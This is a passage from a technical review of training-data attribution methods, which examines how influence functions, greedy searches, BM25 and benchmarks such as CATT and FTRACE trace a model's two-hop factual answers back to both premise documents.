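Damping also shrinks the pair term more than the first-order scores. If it reduces each parameter shift from −1 to −0.09, the two first-order scores add up to −0.18 instead of −2. The pair term falls from 1 to 0.0081, from half the size of the first-order total to less than 5% of it. Repeating each premise across documents has a similar effect. With 30 documents for each premise, each document has a first-order score of about −1/30, but each pair of documents, one for each premise, has a pair term of only 1/900. The 900 pair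 terms still add up to 1, so grouping paraphrases before looking for interactions would help.

### How well the estimates match retraining

Basu and colleagues compared their estimates with the results of retraining without 1.6% to 60% of the training examples. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, the second-order correction almost always raised the correlation with retraining by more than 40% when they removed over 36% of the examples at random. The gain was slight for small random groups. When all the removed examples showed the same digit, the gain was at least 15% at every group size.

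The correction helped much less for a neural network with two hidden layers, where the second-order estimate was only marginally better than the first-order one. Both estimates were too small, and neither correlated significantly with the retraining results.

Heo and colleagues tested six combinations of dataset and model. Four classified images, with models ranging from logistic regression to a nine-layer network, and two predicted numbers, such as the strength of concrete. For each combination, they retrained the model without each of 50 groups of similar examples, usually with 400 examples per group. They then checked whether each method ranked the groups by their real effect on the test loss.

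Adding the interaction term gave the highest rank correlation in all six cases, with a gain of up to 0.67 over first-order influence. Summed TRAK scores did about as well as first-order influence. Adding Basu's correction to the interaction term either made almost no difference or lowered the correlation substantially. This suggests that the combination is unreliable in neural networks, although in theory it would cover both repeated documents and premise pairs.

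They also used the interaction term to choose fine-tuning data for Llama 3.1 8B. Each method selected 13,534 of about 270,000 instruction-following examples for each of seven tasks. The selection rule adds one example at a time and penalises examples that resemble those already chosen.

| Selection method | Average score on seven tasks | Grade-school maths | Algebra questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.0 | 46.8 | 24.7 |
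| First-order influence | 57.3 | 19.4 | 20.6 |
| First-order influence with the interaction term | 66.9 | 52.7 | 30.9 |

The method with the interaction term was the best of six on five of the seven tasks. Selecting the examples with the highest first-order scores was worse than random selection on average, which is consistent with the top examples repeating each other. The two influence methods used the same gradients, so comparing them isolates the interaction term well. The comparison shows that the term helps avoid redundancy, but finding documents that depend on each other is a different task.

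A summed score near zero can mean that every example has a weak effect, or that strong effects cancel out. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Groups Don't Move as One*. They divide a group into clusters with similar estimated effects on the parameters, and give each cluster its own weight instead of simply adding the clusters. Their weights account for the curvature that the removed examples supplied, much as Basu and colleagues do.

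R² here is the share of the variation in the real changes that an estimate explains. Using two clusters instead of rescaling the whole group by one number raised the median R² from 0.891 to 0.945 for logistic regression on images of dogs and fish, from 0.965 to 0.975 for an image network, and only from 0.993 to 0.995 for a small network that reads digits. These tests compared the estimates with the local response that damped influence functions approximate, not with the result of retraining, so the high R² values do not show that the estimates predict retraining equally well.

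Choi and colleagues also found that first-order estimates were less accurate when the members' scores for a question varied more, but this variation would not help to detect documents A and B. At a = b = 1 the two documents' scores are equal, yet the first-order estimate is wrong by a factor of two. Choi and colleagues' method also cannot represent a × b because, like Basu and colleagues, they treat the answer as linear in the parameters.

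None of these experiments uses two-hop facts. Their groups contain hundreds or thousands of examples, chosen at random or for their similarity, whereas a premise pair can be two documents with little in common.

### The cost of searching for pairs

Calculating the pair term is easy if a researcher already suspects documents A and B, but searching for an unknown pair is much harder. A corpus of a million documents has about 500 billion pairs. At one microsecond per pair, checking them all would take nearly six days for a single question. If noise gave one unrelated pair in a million a high pair term, the search would also return about 500,000 false alarms.

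The number of combinations grows even faster for larger groups. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, calculate that checking every group of 10 among only 100 data points would take about 200 days at the same speed. Their exact method avoids this search for regressions that estimate a single coefficient, but it relies on a formula that neural networks do not have.

Ranking the documents by first-order score and checking only pairs among the top 1,000 would reduce the search to 499,500 pairs, which would take half a second. But this would miss any pair with a premise outside the top 1,000, and document A could easily rank lower than that if thousands of documents record births in Lunmark.

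A compromise would require only one of the two premises to be in the top 1,000. The researcher multiplies the parameter shift of each of those documents by T and compares the result with the shift of every other document in the corpus. In the a × b example, multiplying document B's shift by T gives a vector along a, so document A has a pair term of 1 with B, and further copies of B have 0. The whole search takes about a billion comparisons, or 17 minutes at one microsecond each.

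These times don't include preparing the parameter shifts. Heo and colleagues needed 22 GPU-hours to extract projected gradients for their 270,000 examples, but only about 50 seconds for each task's greedy search. The shifts computed for Ada Quill's question could be reused for other questions, but T would have to be recomputed because each answer has its own curvature.

### Searching one document at a time

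A greedy search avoids scoring every pair of documents by choosing the best document first and then choosing the second given the first. It needs only two passes over the corpus to select two documents, but the result depends on whether the search simulates removing documents or adding extra copies of them.

Suppose the search has already chosen document A, with the logit as the target. In a search based on removal, document B scores −1 + 1 = 0, the same as an irrelevant document, because the answer is already lost. Any decoy that lowers the logit would rank above it. In a search based on adding copies, document B scores 1 + 1 = 2, and a copy of document A scores only 1. A search for premise pairs should therefore add copies of documents.

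*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) develops a greedy search that uses only gradients to find the documents that would most reduce the uncertainty about an answer. After each choice, the search subtracts from the question's gradient the part that the chosen documents already account for, then repeats with what remains. A noise setting controls how much it subtracts.

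Return to the case where the marriage is the stronger fact (a = 3 and b = 1), so the question's gradient is (1, 3). Let document A's gradient be (1, 0) and document B's (0, 1). The search scores each document by the square of the overlap, so document B comes first with 9 and document A gets 1. The scores in the next round depend on the noise setting:

| Noise setting | Document A | A second copy of document B |
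|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.07 |

The search finds document A next with the lower setting, but with the higher one it picks the copy of document B and could go on to fill the list with paraphrases of the birthplace. This kind of search could improve both-premise recall, but it does not test whether the model joined the documents. It doesn't use the curvature of the answer, so it would give the same result for an a + b model with the same gradients. A decoy that raises "Lunmark" for a separate reason could also rank ahead of document A.

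The method suits large collections because each step is a similarity search, which a vector database can do without comparing every document. Preparing the compressed gradients takes about as much computation as one pass of training. In one test, Tailor and colleagues planted 50 images with the same hidden trigger in each class of an image dataset. The version of their search designed for vector databases found 97.4% of the relevant images among its top 50, compared with 5.8% for influence functions with EK-FAC and 0.9% for TRAK. But comparing the network's internal representations found 98.5%. Images with the same trigger are also easier to find together than two unlike documents.

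Their test, which selects a small training set, is closer to finding both premises because the chosen images must complement each other. With 500 images, a network trained on the exact greedy selection reached 35.3% accuracy, compared with 30.8% for a random selection and 15.7% for the images with the highest TRAK scores. Much of TRAK's disadvantage came from choosing too many images from the same classes.

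A greedy search cannot undo its first choice. Konrad and Kuschnig give an example with five data points in which the most influential single point is not among the three that matter most together, so the search cannot find those three. For Ada Quill's question, the first choice might be a document about another person born in Lunmark. Starting a separate search from each of the top 1,000 documents would reduce this risk, but it would take about a billion comparisons, as many as checking those documents against the whole corpus.

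## Benchmarks in which the source documents are known

Gradient-based searches for a pair of documents need the model and a lot of computation. A text search needs only the corpus, but the question about Ada Quill's spouse doesn't name Tomas Verrin, so searching for its words finds only one of the two documents.

### Searching for the pair by its words

BM25 scores a document by adding up a weight for each word it shares with the query. If all documents are about the same length and use each word once, the weight is roughly log(N/n), where N is the number of documents in the corpus and n is the number that contain the word.

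Suppose a corpus of 10,000 such documents contains documents A and B and the three decoys from the two-document test. "Ada" and "Quill" appear in two documents, "Tomas" and "Verrin" in three, and "Lunmark" in 50, all of them birth records. "Born" and "married" each appear in 1,000, and no document uses "spouse". Words such as "was" are too common to matter. The scores are then:

| Document | Question | Question and reply | Question, reply and words of document A |
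|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Ada Quill is married to Tomas Verrin." | 17.0 | 17.0 | 35.6 |
| B: "Tomas Verrin was born in Lunmark." | 2.3 | 7.6 | 23.8 |
| "Ada Quill studied botany in Hesselby." | 17.0 | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| "Tomas Verrin plays the cello." | 0 | 0 | 16.2 |
| "Mira Dalgaard was born in Lunmark." | 2.3 | 7.6 | 7.6 |

With the question alone, document A ties for first place with the botany decoy. Document B shares only the word "born" with the question, so it ties with every other birth record and could rank anywhere from 3rd to 1,002nd. Adding the reply raises document B's score, but it raises the scores of the other 49 Lunmark birth records equally, so document B could still rank anywhere from 3rd to 52nd. Adding document A's text brings in "Tomas" and "Verrin", which moves document B up to second place, behind A.

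The last step works only if the researcher starts from document A, but the scores do not distinguish document A from the botany decoy. Starting from the decoy would leave document B's score at 7.6. A researcher could start from each document about Ada Quill in turn and keep only pairs in which the second document contains the reply and shares a rare name with the first. In this corpus, only the pair of documents A and B passes. But if another document said "Ada Quill's teacher is Mira Dalgaard", that document and Mira Dalgaard's birth record would also pass, because word matching does not distinguish a teacher from a spouse.

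*Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Mo, Mo and Zhu, 2026) measured how well repeated search works on MuSiQue, a set of questions that need two to four facts. GPT-4.1-mini broke each question into steps, and BM25 fetched three passages for each step. GPT-4.1-mini judged that the passages collected so far contained the needed fact for 68.5% of first steps and 43.7% of second steps. Later steps depend on entities found in earlier steps, so a failed first search usually makes the next one fail too.

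They also found that in about 9% of steps, the search returned the passage that MuSiQue marks as correct, but the passage did not state the fact. The figure is 27% if a step can also count passages fetched for earlier steps. Switching to an embedding-based search did not reduce the number. Anyone who takes premise documents from an existing question set should therefore check that each pair entails the answer.

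None of these searches uses the model, so the scores in the table would be the same if the model had guessed "Lunmark" or trained on a different corpus. The scores show that documents A and B together state the answer, but not that the documents caused the reply. The searches are still useful because they reduce about 50 million possible pairs to one or a few, and retraining four versions of the model can then test those.

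### Scoring each hop separately

A researcher can also split the question before using any attribution method. Instead of tracing "Lunmark" as the answer to the two-hop question, the researcher traces two simpler answers:

- "Who is Ada Quill's spouse?" with the answer "Tomas Verrin"
- "Where was Tomas Verrin born?" with the answer "Lunmark"

The researcher then takes the top documents from each list. BM25 ranks document A first for the marriage question, with a score of 33.3, and document B first for the birthplace question, with a score of 23.8. The decoys score 17.0 or less in both lists.

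Tracing the answers to the two separate questions is a useful baseline for gradient-based methods. If a method finds both premises this way but misses one when tracing the two-hop answer, the problem is in how it handles the joined answer. If it also misses one with the separate questions, the problem does not come from composition.

The baseline needs the bridge entity. In an invented corpus the researcher knows it, but otherwise someone has to ask the model, which may name the wrong person. The baseline also traces the model's answers to the two separate questions instead of its answer to the two-hop question. Balesni and colleagues' models answered the separate questions correctly but the two-hop questions only at chance. If such a model guessed "Lunmark" correctly, the baseline would return documents A and B even though the model never combined them. And if a model stores Verrin's birthplace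 once for direct questions and again for use as a second step, the documents behind the two copies may differ.

### Tracing single facts

Scoring each hop separately can work only as well as the method traces single facts, and results on single facts vary between benchmarks. On the real facts in FTRACE, the 2022 benchmark by Akyürek and colleagues, BM25 had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.78, compared with 0.68 for the best combination of TracIn and embeddings. On invented facts, TracIn scored 1.00 and BM25 scored 0.88.

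In the test with invented facts, unlike the other, the model had never seen the facts before, so it must have learned them from the documents being ranked. Each invented entity also had several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", so a question and its source often shared fewer words. In both tests, the scores of the model-based methods are upper limits, because these methods only had to rank a few hundred candidates that always included every correct document.

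Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, also reworded the evidence to reduce its overlap with the query. BM25 did worse than influence functions on their benchmark, and they concluded that no method was best across all tasks. Yu and colleagues point out that these benchmarks differ in corpus, questions and task, so nobody can tell which difference caused the conflicting results.

### The Controlled Attribution Benchmark

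In October 2026 Yu and colleagues introduced the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), which changes one property of the training documents at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on two kinds of invented facts.

The first task, function bindings, teaches the model that a new function always returns the same new symbol. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training documents in seven styles, including tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. The test prompts have the form "The output of f2(67) is", and neither this wording nor the prompts' input numbers appear in the training documents.

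The second task, routing rules, teaches the model to send objects to one of two queues, Cedar or Birch. For example, a suitcase with a red strap goes to Birch and any other suitcase goes to Cedar, whether or not it is torn, locked or heavy. The test prompts use a new noun, such as "valise", and a new combination of properties.

The main experiments used 50 facts, with up to 50 documents per fact. They measured recall@N, where N is the number of documents that state the fact. A random ranking scores 0.02 at every N, or 0.01 with decoys.

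#### Repeated documents and decoys

On function bindings, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50, while EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient-based methods never exceeded 0.35. Increasing the number of facts had less effect.

Repeating a fact across many documents spreads the credit among them, which would lower recall, but this may not be the whole explanation. Yu and colleagues trained every model for about 1,000 steps, so the model saw each document 200 times when each fact had one document, but only four times when each fact had 50. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of more documents from the effect of less training on each.

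For a two-hop question, it would be too lenient to count a premise as found if any of its 50 documents is in the top 50. The corpus has 2,500 documents, so 50 picked at random include at least one of the premise's documents 64% of the time. A test with many paraphrases of each premise needs a much smaller cutoff.

CATT includes one decoy for each document that states a fact. Each decoy copies the test prompt and its answer but concerns a different function. The decoys cut TRAK's recall to nearly zero at every level of repetition and also lowered EK-FAC's. For Ada Quill's question, a comparable decoy would be "Mira Dalgaard's spouse was born in Lunmark".

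On routing rules, no gradient-based method had recall above 0.32. With three documents per rule, the models got 69% of the test prompts right, compared with 50% for guessing, so the labelled documents may not have caused many of those answers. But with 50 documents per rule, the models got 96% right, so poor learning can't explain the low recall in that case.

#### Why BM25 did well

BM25 performed well throughout. Each function has a name that no other function's documents use, and each rule has its own set of property words, so a prompt shares rare words with the documents that answer it. Yu and colleagues regard this as a weakness of the benchmark and call for datasets in which word overlap is a less reliable guide to the relevant documents.

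Two-hop questions would test whether a method can find a document that shares no name with the question, but only for document B, since document A contains the name "Ada Quill" from the question. BM25's high scores in CATT are therefore a reasonable guide to how well it would find document A, but not document B.

BM25 is also far faster. For 500 documents and 200 prompts, it took about five seconds on an ordinary CPU. The job that computed EK-FAC and two simpler gradient scores took almost three hours on an A100 GPU.

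#### Log-odds gradients and the highest-scoring words

Yu and colleagues then looked at the scores of individual tokens. A training document in CATT has roughly 240 tokens, and only a few of them state the fact. The usual method averages over all the tokens, so those few have little effect on the result.

They made two changes. They calculated the documents' gradients from the log-odds instead of the cross-entropy, which stops confident predictions from counting for almost nothing, and they averaged only the ten highest token scores in each document. For plain gradient comparison, with 50 documents per fact and decoys, recall in one model was:

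| | All tokens | Ten highest tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Averaged over all settings, the two changes together raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. The gain was smallest for TrackStar, Chang and colleagues' method, and largest for plain gradient comparison. EK-FAC reached nearly perfect recall on function bindings, even with decoys. Routing rules remained harder, and the best results there came from averaging over more than ten tokens.

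These gains are probably more relevant to document B than to document A. In one routing document, cross-entropy gave the highest scores to the names of the items, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. Log-odds gave the highest scores to the words that match the answer, and the document ranked 12th. Document B contains the answer word "Lunmark", which document A lacks. The results with decoys suggest that the improved scores could also separate document B from documents about other people born in Lunmark.

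Averaging only the top tokens may also help less with short documents. Document A is a single sentence, so ten tokens would cover most of it. It would help more if the marriage were one line in a long article.

Yu and colleagues also tested the log-odds change on FTRACE's real facts by removing the documents that each method ranked highest, retraining the model, and measuring how far its accuracy fell. When they removed the most documents, switching to log-odds raised the drop from 8% to 40% for TRAK. Switching to log-odds and choosing the top tokens together raised it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for plain gradient comparison. Most of the gain came from the log-odds, since choosing the top tokens moved the results by at most six points. This is better evidence than recall that the change finds influential documents, because it measures the effect of removing them. TRAK's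 8% is far below the 34% that Park and colleagues reported for a similar experiment, so its performance seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

#### What CATT implies for two documents

The routing rules are compositional, because the answer depends on both the type of object and one of its properties. But every training document states its rule in full, along with eight worked examples, so one document is always enough to answer the question. Yu and colleagues suggest extending the benchmark to multi-step reasoning, where the support for an answer is spread across several documents.

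Such an extension would have to preserve what the model already knows. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy fell from 49.5% to 31.5% after fine-tuning on function bindings, to 19.7% with decoys added, and to 33.9% after fine-tuning on routing rules. This loss does not matter for tracing an invented fact, but it would matter for a question that joins an invented fact to a real one, because the model might have forgotten the real one.

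### A privacy test with one premise document

Liu and Yang (2024), in *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data*, ran an older test closer to the question about Ada Quill's spouse. They invented people, fine-tuned GPT-2 and Qwen1.5 models on short biographies of them, and asked the models for personal details. The training data also included question-and-answer pairs about some of the details.

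The benchmark has two datasets. In the direct dataset, the biography contains the answer. For example, it says that Liao Tingting was born on Jan. 1, 1912, and the model has to give that date. In the reasoning dataset, the biography says only that she "is born on New Year" and lives near the Oriental Pearl TV Tower, and the model has to answer "01/01" and "Shanghai". New Year and the tower are bridge entities, which appear in neither the question nor the answer.

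A trace counts as successful only if the method ranks the person's own biography above all the others. Liu and Yang traced only correct answers. They compared existing methods, including EK-FAC, with their own method, HAIF. HAIF leaves out the curvature matrix and rescales each token's gradient to the same length before summing the gradients, so no single token can dominate. The rescaling also removes the factor 1 − p that the log-odds gradient avoids, which may partly explain why both the rescaling and the log-odds gradient work.

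| Model | EK-FAC, direct | HAIF, direct | EK-FAC, reasoning | HAIF, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 9.26% | 95.56% | 15.71% | 50.00% |
| Qwen1.5, 0.5 billion | 45.28% | 70.23% | 13.71% | 42.13% |
| Qwen1.5, 1.8 billion | 25.89% | 78.80% | 10.04% | 13.25% |

HAIF did better than EK-FAC everywhere, but it did much worse on the reasoning dataset than on the direct one. This drop would be expected if a document scores lower when it lacks the answer word, as document A does. Even so, HAIF ranked the right biography first for half of GPT-2's reasoning answers, so a gradient-based score can find a first premise. It was far less reliable for the larger Qwen model, where it found the right biography for only 2.56% of the birth dates.

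EK-FAC shows the opposite pattern for GPT-2, scoring higher on the reasoning dataset. The biographies in that dataset are only two sentences long, so perhaps fewer irrelevant tokens interfered.

#### Where the models learned the festival dates

The two-hop question about Liao Tingting needs a second fact, that New Year falls on 1 January. In the examples that Liu and Yang give, festival dates appear only in the question-and-answer pairs, not in the biographies. A model could infer the date of New Year from another person whose biography contains "New Year" and whose answer is "01/01", or it could have learned the date before fine-tuning.

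So the second premise has no document of its own. Because the methods rank only the biographies and not the question-and-answer pairs, the test can measure whether they find the first premise but not whether they find both. It also counts some reasonable results as failures, such as ranking first the biography of someone else born on New Year's Day, which may have helped the model learn the date.

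#### When retraining disagrees with the expected document

Liu and Yang checked their labels with leave-one-out retraining. For 100 people, they removed one biography at a time, retrained Qwen1.5-0.5B, and recorded which removal raised the loss on each answer the most. This was the expected biography for 100% of correct answers in the direct dataset, but only 13.33% in the reasoning dataset.

With 100 biographies, agreement by chance would be 1%, so the expected biography does have some influence. But in most cases, removing some other biography did more damage. Liu and Yang say this is because the model has to reason as well as remember, and other documents affect the reasoning. They add in the appendix that guessing greatly influenced the result.

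Guessing alone could explain an agreement of 13.33% only if about 87% of the correct answers were guesses. Liu and Yang's estimate for Qwen1.5-0.5B is about 11%. They base it on a model trained on the question-and-answer pairs without any biographies, which got about 5.5% of the reasoning questions right. From this, they estimate that the highest possible tracing accuracy for Qwen1.5-0.5B is below 88.83%. The models in the retraining check were trained on data about only 100 people and may have guessed more often, but Liu and Yang do not report how many questions those models got right.

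Noise probably contributed too. The check fails whenever any of the 99 other biographies raises the loss more than the expected one, and Liu and Yang do not report repeating the runs with different random seeds. In the direct dataset, losing the only source of a detail had a large enough effect to stand out despite any noise.

The low agreement therefore makes the tracing results on the reasoning dataset hard to interpret. HAIF, at 50.00%, often finds the document that states the first fact, but that document may not have caused the answer. For the same reason, EK-FAC could have scored 15.71% and still been right about the cause. A two-document test should score attribution methods only on questions where removing either premise changes the answer.

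### No direct test so far

No published experiment appears to report where an attribution method ranks both premise documents for a two-hop answer. Several come close, but each lacks something:

- *Known documents, one per answer.* Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, trained models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and added decoys that cover the same topic without containing the answer. The task is to find the one article that best supports a response.
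- *Two hops, but no training documents.* *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) reports results for each hop on HotpotQA, but it traces answers to text in the prompt. For Llama-3-8B, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.59 for the first hop and 0.51 for the second.
- *Two known documents, but no attribution scores.* Balesni and colleagues knew both premise documents for every question, but their models did not answer the questions correctly.
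- *Several known sources, but an arithmetic task.* Heidari and colleagues checked whether the top groups of training examples covered every relation that an answer needed, but their model wrote out its intermediate steps.

The single-fact results allow a rough guess at how well the methods would do if each hop were scored separately. In CATT, with one document per fact and no decoys, TRAK ranked the correct document first about 90% of the time and EK-FAC 70%. If both facts about Ada Quill were as easy to trace as CATT's and the misses were independent, TRAK would find both premises for about 81% of questions and EK-FAC for about 49%. With decoys, TRAK would find almost none. The changes to the gradients and the averaging might bring EK-FAC close to 100%, but only for facts with names as distinctive as CATT's.

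Tracing the two-hop answer directly would probably be harder. In Liu and Yang's test, EK-FAC ranked the first premise at the top for only 10% to 16% of the answers in the table, which suggests that this premise is the obstacle. If EK-FAC did no better on Ada Quill's question at a similarly strict cutoff, both-premise recall would be at most 16%, however well it found document B.

FTRACE's invented dataset might allow a direct test without a new corpus. Its 50,000 facts link 5,000 entities at random, so each entity is the subject of ten facts on average, and the facts form about 500,000 two-hop chains. The sources of both facts in each chain are known, although Akyürek and colleagues ask only about single facts. Every training example states two facts, so a researcher would have to discard chains whose two facts ever share an example. The larger problem is getting a model to answer the two-hop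 questions, which would probably take extra help such as Lin and colleagues' identity examples.

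## Top-ranked documents for models trained on large corpora

Invented facts usually have a few clearly worded sources each. In ordinary text, one newspaper notice might record a marriage while a thousand pages mention a birthplace, and an attribution method has to find these sources among millions of other documents. The top-ranked documents for a pretrained model show how the methods perform on such text at a realistic scale.

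Top-ranked documents cannot show directly whether a method found both premises of a two-hop answer, because real facts have no known list of sources and some document may state the answer outright. Researchers have to search the corpus for the sources or remove them.

### Removing a fact's sentences and retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models with the GPT-2 architecture on 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and on 4.8 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They tested the models on relations between two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, with 5 to 60 candidate answers per question. They counted a model as knowing a fact only if it ranked the right answer first for all three wordings of the question. They considered only facts whose two entities occur together at least ten times in the corpus.

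For each fact that a model knew, they deleted every sentence that names both entities. They also deleted sentences that name only one of them, if the corpus mentions that entity fewer than 30,000 times. Then they retrained the model on the rest. Converted from percentages into approximate numbers of facts, the results were:

| Corpus | Facts tested | Known before filtering | Lost after filtering | Still known |
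|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus | 601 | 113 | 52 | 61 |
| Wikipedia | 3,221 | 660 | 261 | 399 |

The retrained models still got more than half of the known facts right after training without any of the sentences the filter found. They may have guessed from a short list of candidates, or the filter may have missed sentences that use an unusual name for an entity. The models may also have inferred the answer from other facts, but only if the corpus mentions both entities at least 30,000 times, because the filter deleted every sentence naming a rarer entity, including any premise.

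The retrained models also got about 30 and 160 facts right that the original models had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues explain these gains by the loss of competing answers. For example, a model trained without the sentences about Warsaw can correctly name Prague as the Czech capital. But the experiment used only one random seed, so some facts may have changed in either direction by chance, including some of the 52 and 261.

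The researchers then tried to trace the lost facts with three methods. GradSim compares compressed gradients without a curvature correction. K-FAC is EK-FAC without its final scale correction. TrackStar, Chang and colleagues' method, adds its own corrections, described below. Each method ranked 5 million sampled sentences and the fact's own sentences by how much more each one supported the right statement ("Paris is in France") than a wrong one ("Paris is in Germany").

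At best, 35% of the top ten sentences named both entities for the Common Corpus model and 26% for the Wikipedia model. TrackStar did best on facts, and GradSim was the weakest method overall. Precision reached 86% for one grammatical pattern, sentences like "There are few cars". The figures for facts may be too low, because the researchers counted one-entity sentences as misses even though the filter also deleted many of them.

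Scoring documents by the difference between a right statement and a wrong one also puts BM25 at a disadvantage. The two statements share every word except the answer, so only the answer affects the score. For Ada Quill's question, document A would get a BM25 score of zero.

### Could one-entity sentences be premises?

For the Wikipedia model, only 19% of the sentences K-FAC ranked in its top ten named both of the fact's entities. Another 66% named just one, as documents A and B would, so some of those sentences could in principle be premises.

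For the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, a count of entity names puts "The Sejm meets in Warsaw" and "Warsaw was cold in January" in the same category, because each names one of the two entities. But the first could act as a premise if another sentence says that the Sejm is part of Poland's parliament, which would link Warsaw to Poland, while the second has no such partner.

The top ten sentences contained more evidence of surface matching. About 22% of them had no finite verb, and most of these mentioned a correct entity, as in "Buenos Aires, October 23." Such a fragment hardly states a relation, so it is unlikely to be a premise. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to their scaling of every gradient to the same length, which gives a single mention more weight in a short text. Other top sentences gave the same relation for a different answer, such as Germany with "capital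 of" (4% to 9%), or contained the relation's wording but no entity (2% to 13%).

One-entity sentences are also far more common than sentences with both entities, and many of them probably just make the answer word more likely, as a document about any Lunmark birth would. The 66% is therefore weak evidence about composition. To find real premises, a researcher could look for pairs of top-ranked sentences that share a rare name, as in the word search for Ada Quill's documents, and then check whether removing either sentence's fact weakens the model's answer.

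Sindlinger and colleagues deliberately chose properties that single examples could carry, but they still concluded that interactions between examples played a considerable role and that facts were especially hard to isolate.

### Answers and reasoning steps among the top 500

Ruis and colleagues studied larger models, the 7- and 35-billion-parameter versions of Cohere's Command R. Each model answered 40 factual questions, half of them incorrectly, and 40 mathematical questions, for which it wrote out its reasoning. The mathematical questions covered slopes of lines for both models, two-step arithmetic for the smaller one and linear equations for the larger one. For each question, the researchers used EK-FAC to rank 5 million passages from the pretraining data, each 512 tokens long.

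The researchers searched the top 500 passages for each answer, after dividing each passage's score by the length of its gradient to reduce noise. They found a passage stating the whole answer for 55% of the factual questions that the smaller model answered correctly (11 of 20) and for 30% with the larger model (6 of 20). They think the larger model's rate was lower because its questions were more obscure, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened.

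The factual questions they quote do not test composition. The closest is "What is the tallest mountain in the world and how tall is it?", which asks for two facts. But the top-ranked passage, a list of trivia, gives both the name and the height, and the model's reply includes the intermediate answer, Mount Everest.

The arithmetic questions are closer to two-hop questions. To work out (5 − 3) × 12, the model needs 5 − 3 = 2 and 2 × 12 = 24, which two different documents might state. Ruis and colleagues counted an answer as found if separate passages supplied all the steps, which happened for two of the smaller model's questions and none of the larger model's. In a web post about the study, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) give the ranks of the two passages as 67 and 83 for one question, and 2 and 68 for the other.

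An influence function can place both halves of an answer in the top 500 out of 5 million passages. However, the passage at rank 2 was a worksheet on the order of operations that also ranked in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so it probably mattered more as arithmetic practice than as a source for 5 − 3 = 2. For a third question, the two passages containing the steps ranked 896,542nd and 4,997,351st, which puts the second among the passages with the most negative scores. These cases don't show that the method finds both premises two times out of three, because the researchers searched the top 500 thoroughly and the other passages only in part.

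In a wider search, the researchers found 43 passages that contained a reasoning step for the smaller model's questions, and 9 of them ranked in the top 1,000. Of 73 passages with the full answer to a factual question, 35 ranked that high. A model can calculate 5 − 3 without having memorised the result, but it can't calculate whom Ada Quill married, so this comparison doesn't show that premises are harder to find than complete answers.

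#### How influence spreads

Passages had less total influence per unit of information in the reply for reasoning questions than for factual ones, and the amount varied less between questions. The same passages also tended to matter for every reasoning question of the same type. The scores of all 5 million passages had a correlation of 0.89 between two questions that needed the same steps with different numbers. The average correlation between pairs of factual questions was 0.06 with the smaller model and 0.03 with the larger one.

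Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learned procedures from many documents instead of looking up the result of each step. These procedures resemble the parameter c in the product example, which represents the general ability to join facts. Many documents about other families could contribute to that ability.

Unexpectedly, influence was slightly more concentrated at the top of the rankings for the larger model's reasoning questions than for its factual ones. This may be noise, since the top-ranked passage for the reasoning question with the most concentrated influence was unrelated to the prompt.

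Sampling would be a bigger problem for two-hop questions than for single facts, since a method can rank only the documents in its sample and a two-hop answer needs two of them. If each fact had only one source, a sample of 1% of the training documents would include the source of a single fact one time in 100, but both sources for a two-hop answer only one time in 10,000.

Results may also differ between models. For 36 prompts given to both models, the average correlation between their influence scores was 0.02, although the two had trained on the same data. Most of the 5 million passages are irrelevant to any given question, so this correlation mainly reflects noise. One example suggests that the top ranks can differ too. A passage explaining that a housefly larva is a maggot ranked 6th for the larger model, while no passage with this answer was highly influential for the smaller one.

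### Ranking an entire pretraining corpus

Chang and colleagues avoided sampling altogether. They pretrained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a corpus of 365 million web passages, and ranked every passage for about 5,400 factual questions. TrackStar, the method they developed for this, has four steps:

1. Divide each entry of a passage's gradient by that entry's typical size, which the optimiser has already estimated during training.
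2. Compress the gradient to 65,536 numbers. Even so, the compressed gradients for C4 take up 87 terabytes.
3. Apply a curvature correction that also plays down the directions that the test questions have in common.
4. Scale the gradient to a length of 1, so that long passages don't dominate.

The third step could help with a set of two-hop questions. The questions would all use the wording "Where was X's spouse born?" and perhaps all require the general ability to join facts, so the correction would lower the scores of documents that matter to all of them. The documents about Ada Quill and Tomas Verrin should then stand out more.

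Chang and colleagues had another model judge whether each top-ranked passage stated the fact. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on each of the top ten passages separately and averaged the change in the probability of the correct answer.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Recall@10 | Rise in the answer's probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 0.845 | 0.83 |
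| Embeddings (Gecko) | 0.636 | 0.826 | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 0.515 | 2.11 |
| TrackStar without steps 3 and 4 | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.04 |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability two and a half times as much as BM25's did. The same happened on a smaller collection of Wikipedia sentences with labelled facts, where an extra training step on the labelled sentences raised the probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for TrackStar's choices.

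The extra training step measures a passage's effect on the finished model, which may differ from its effect earlier in training. If the model learned a fact well from a passage, another step on that passage may change little. For example, an extra step on document A might have little effect because the model already knows the marriage. BM25's lower score therefore does not prove that its passages were unimportant.

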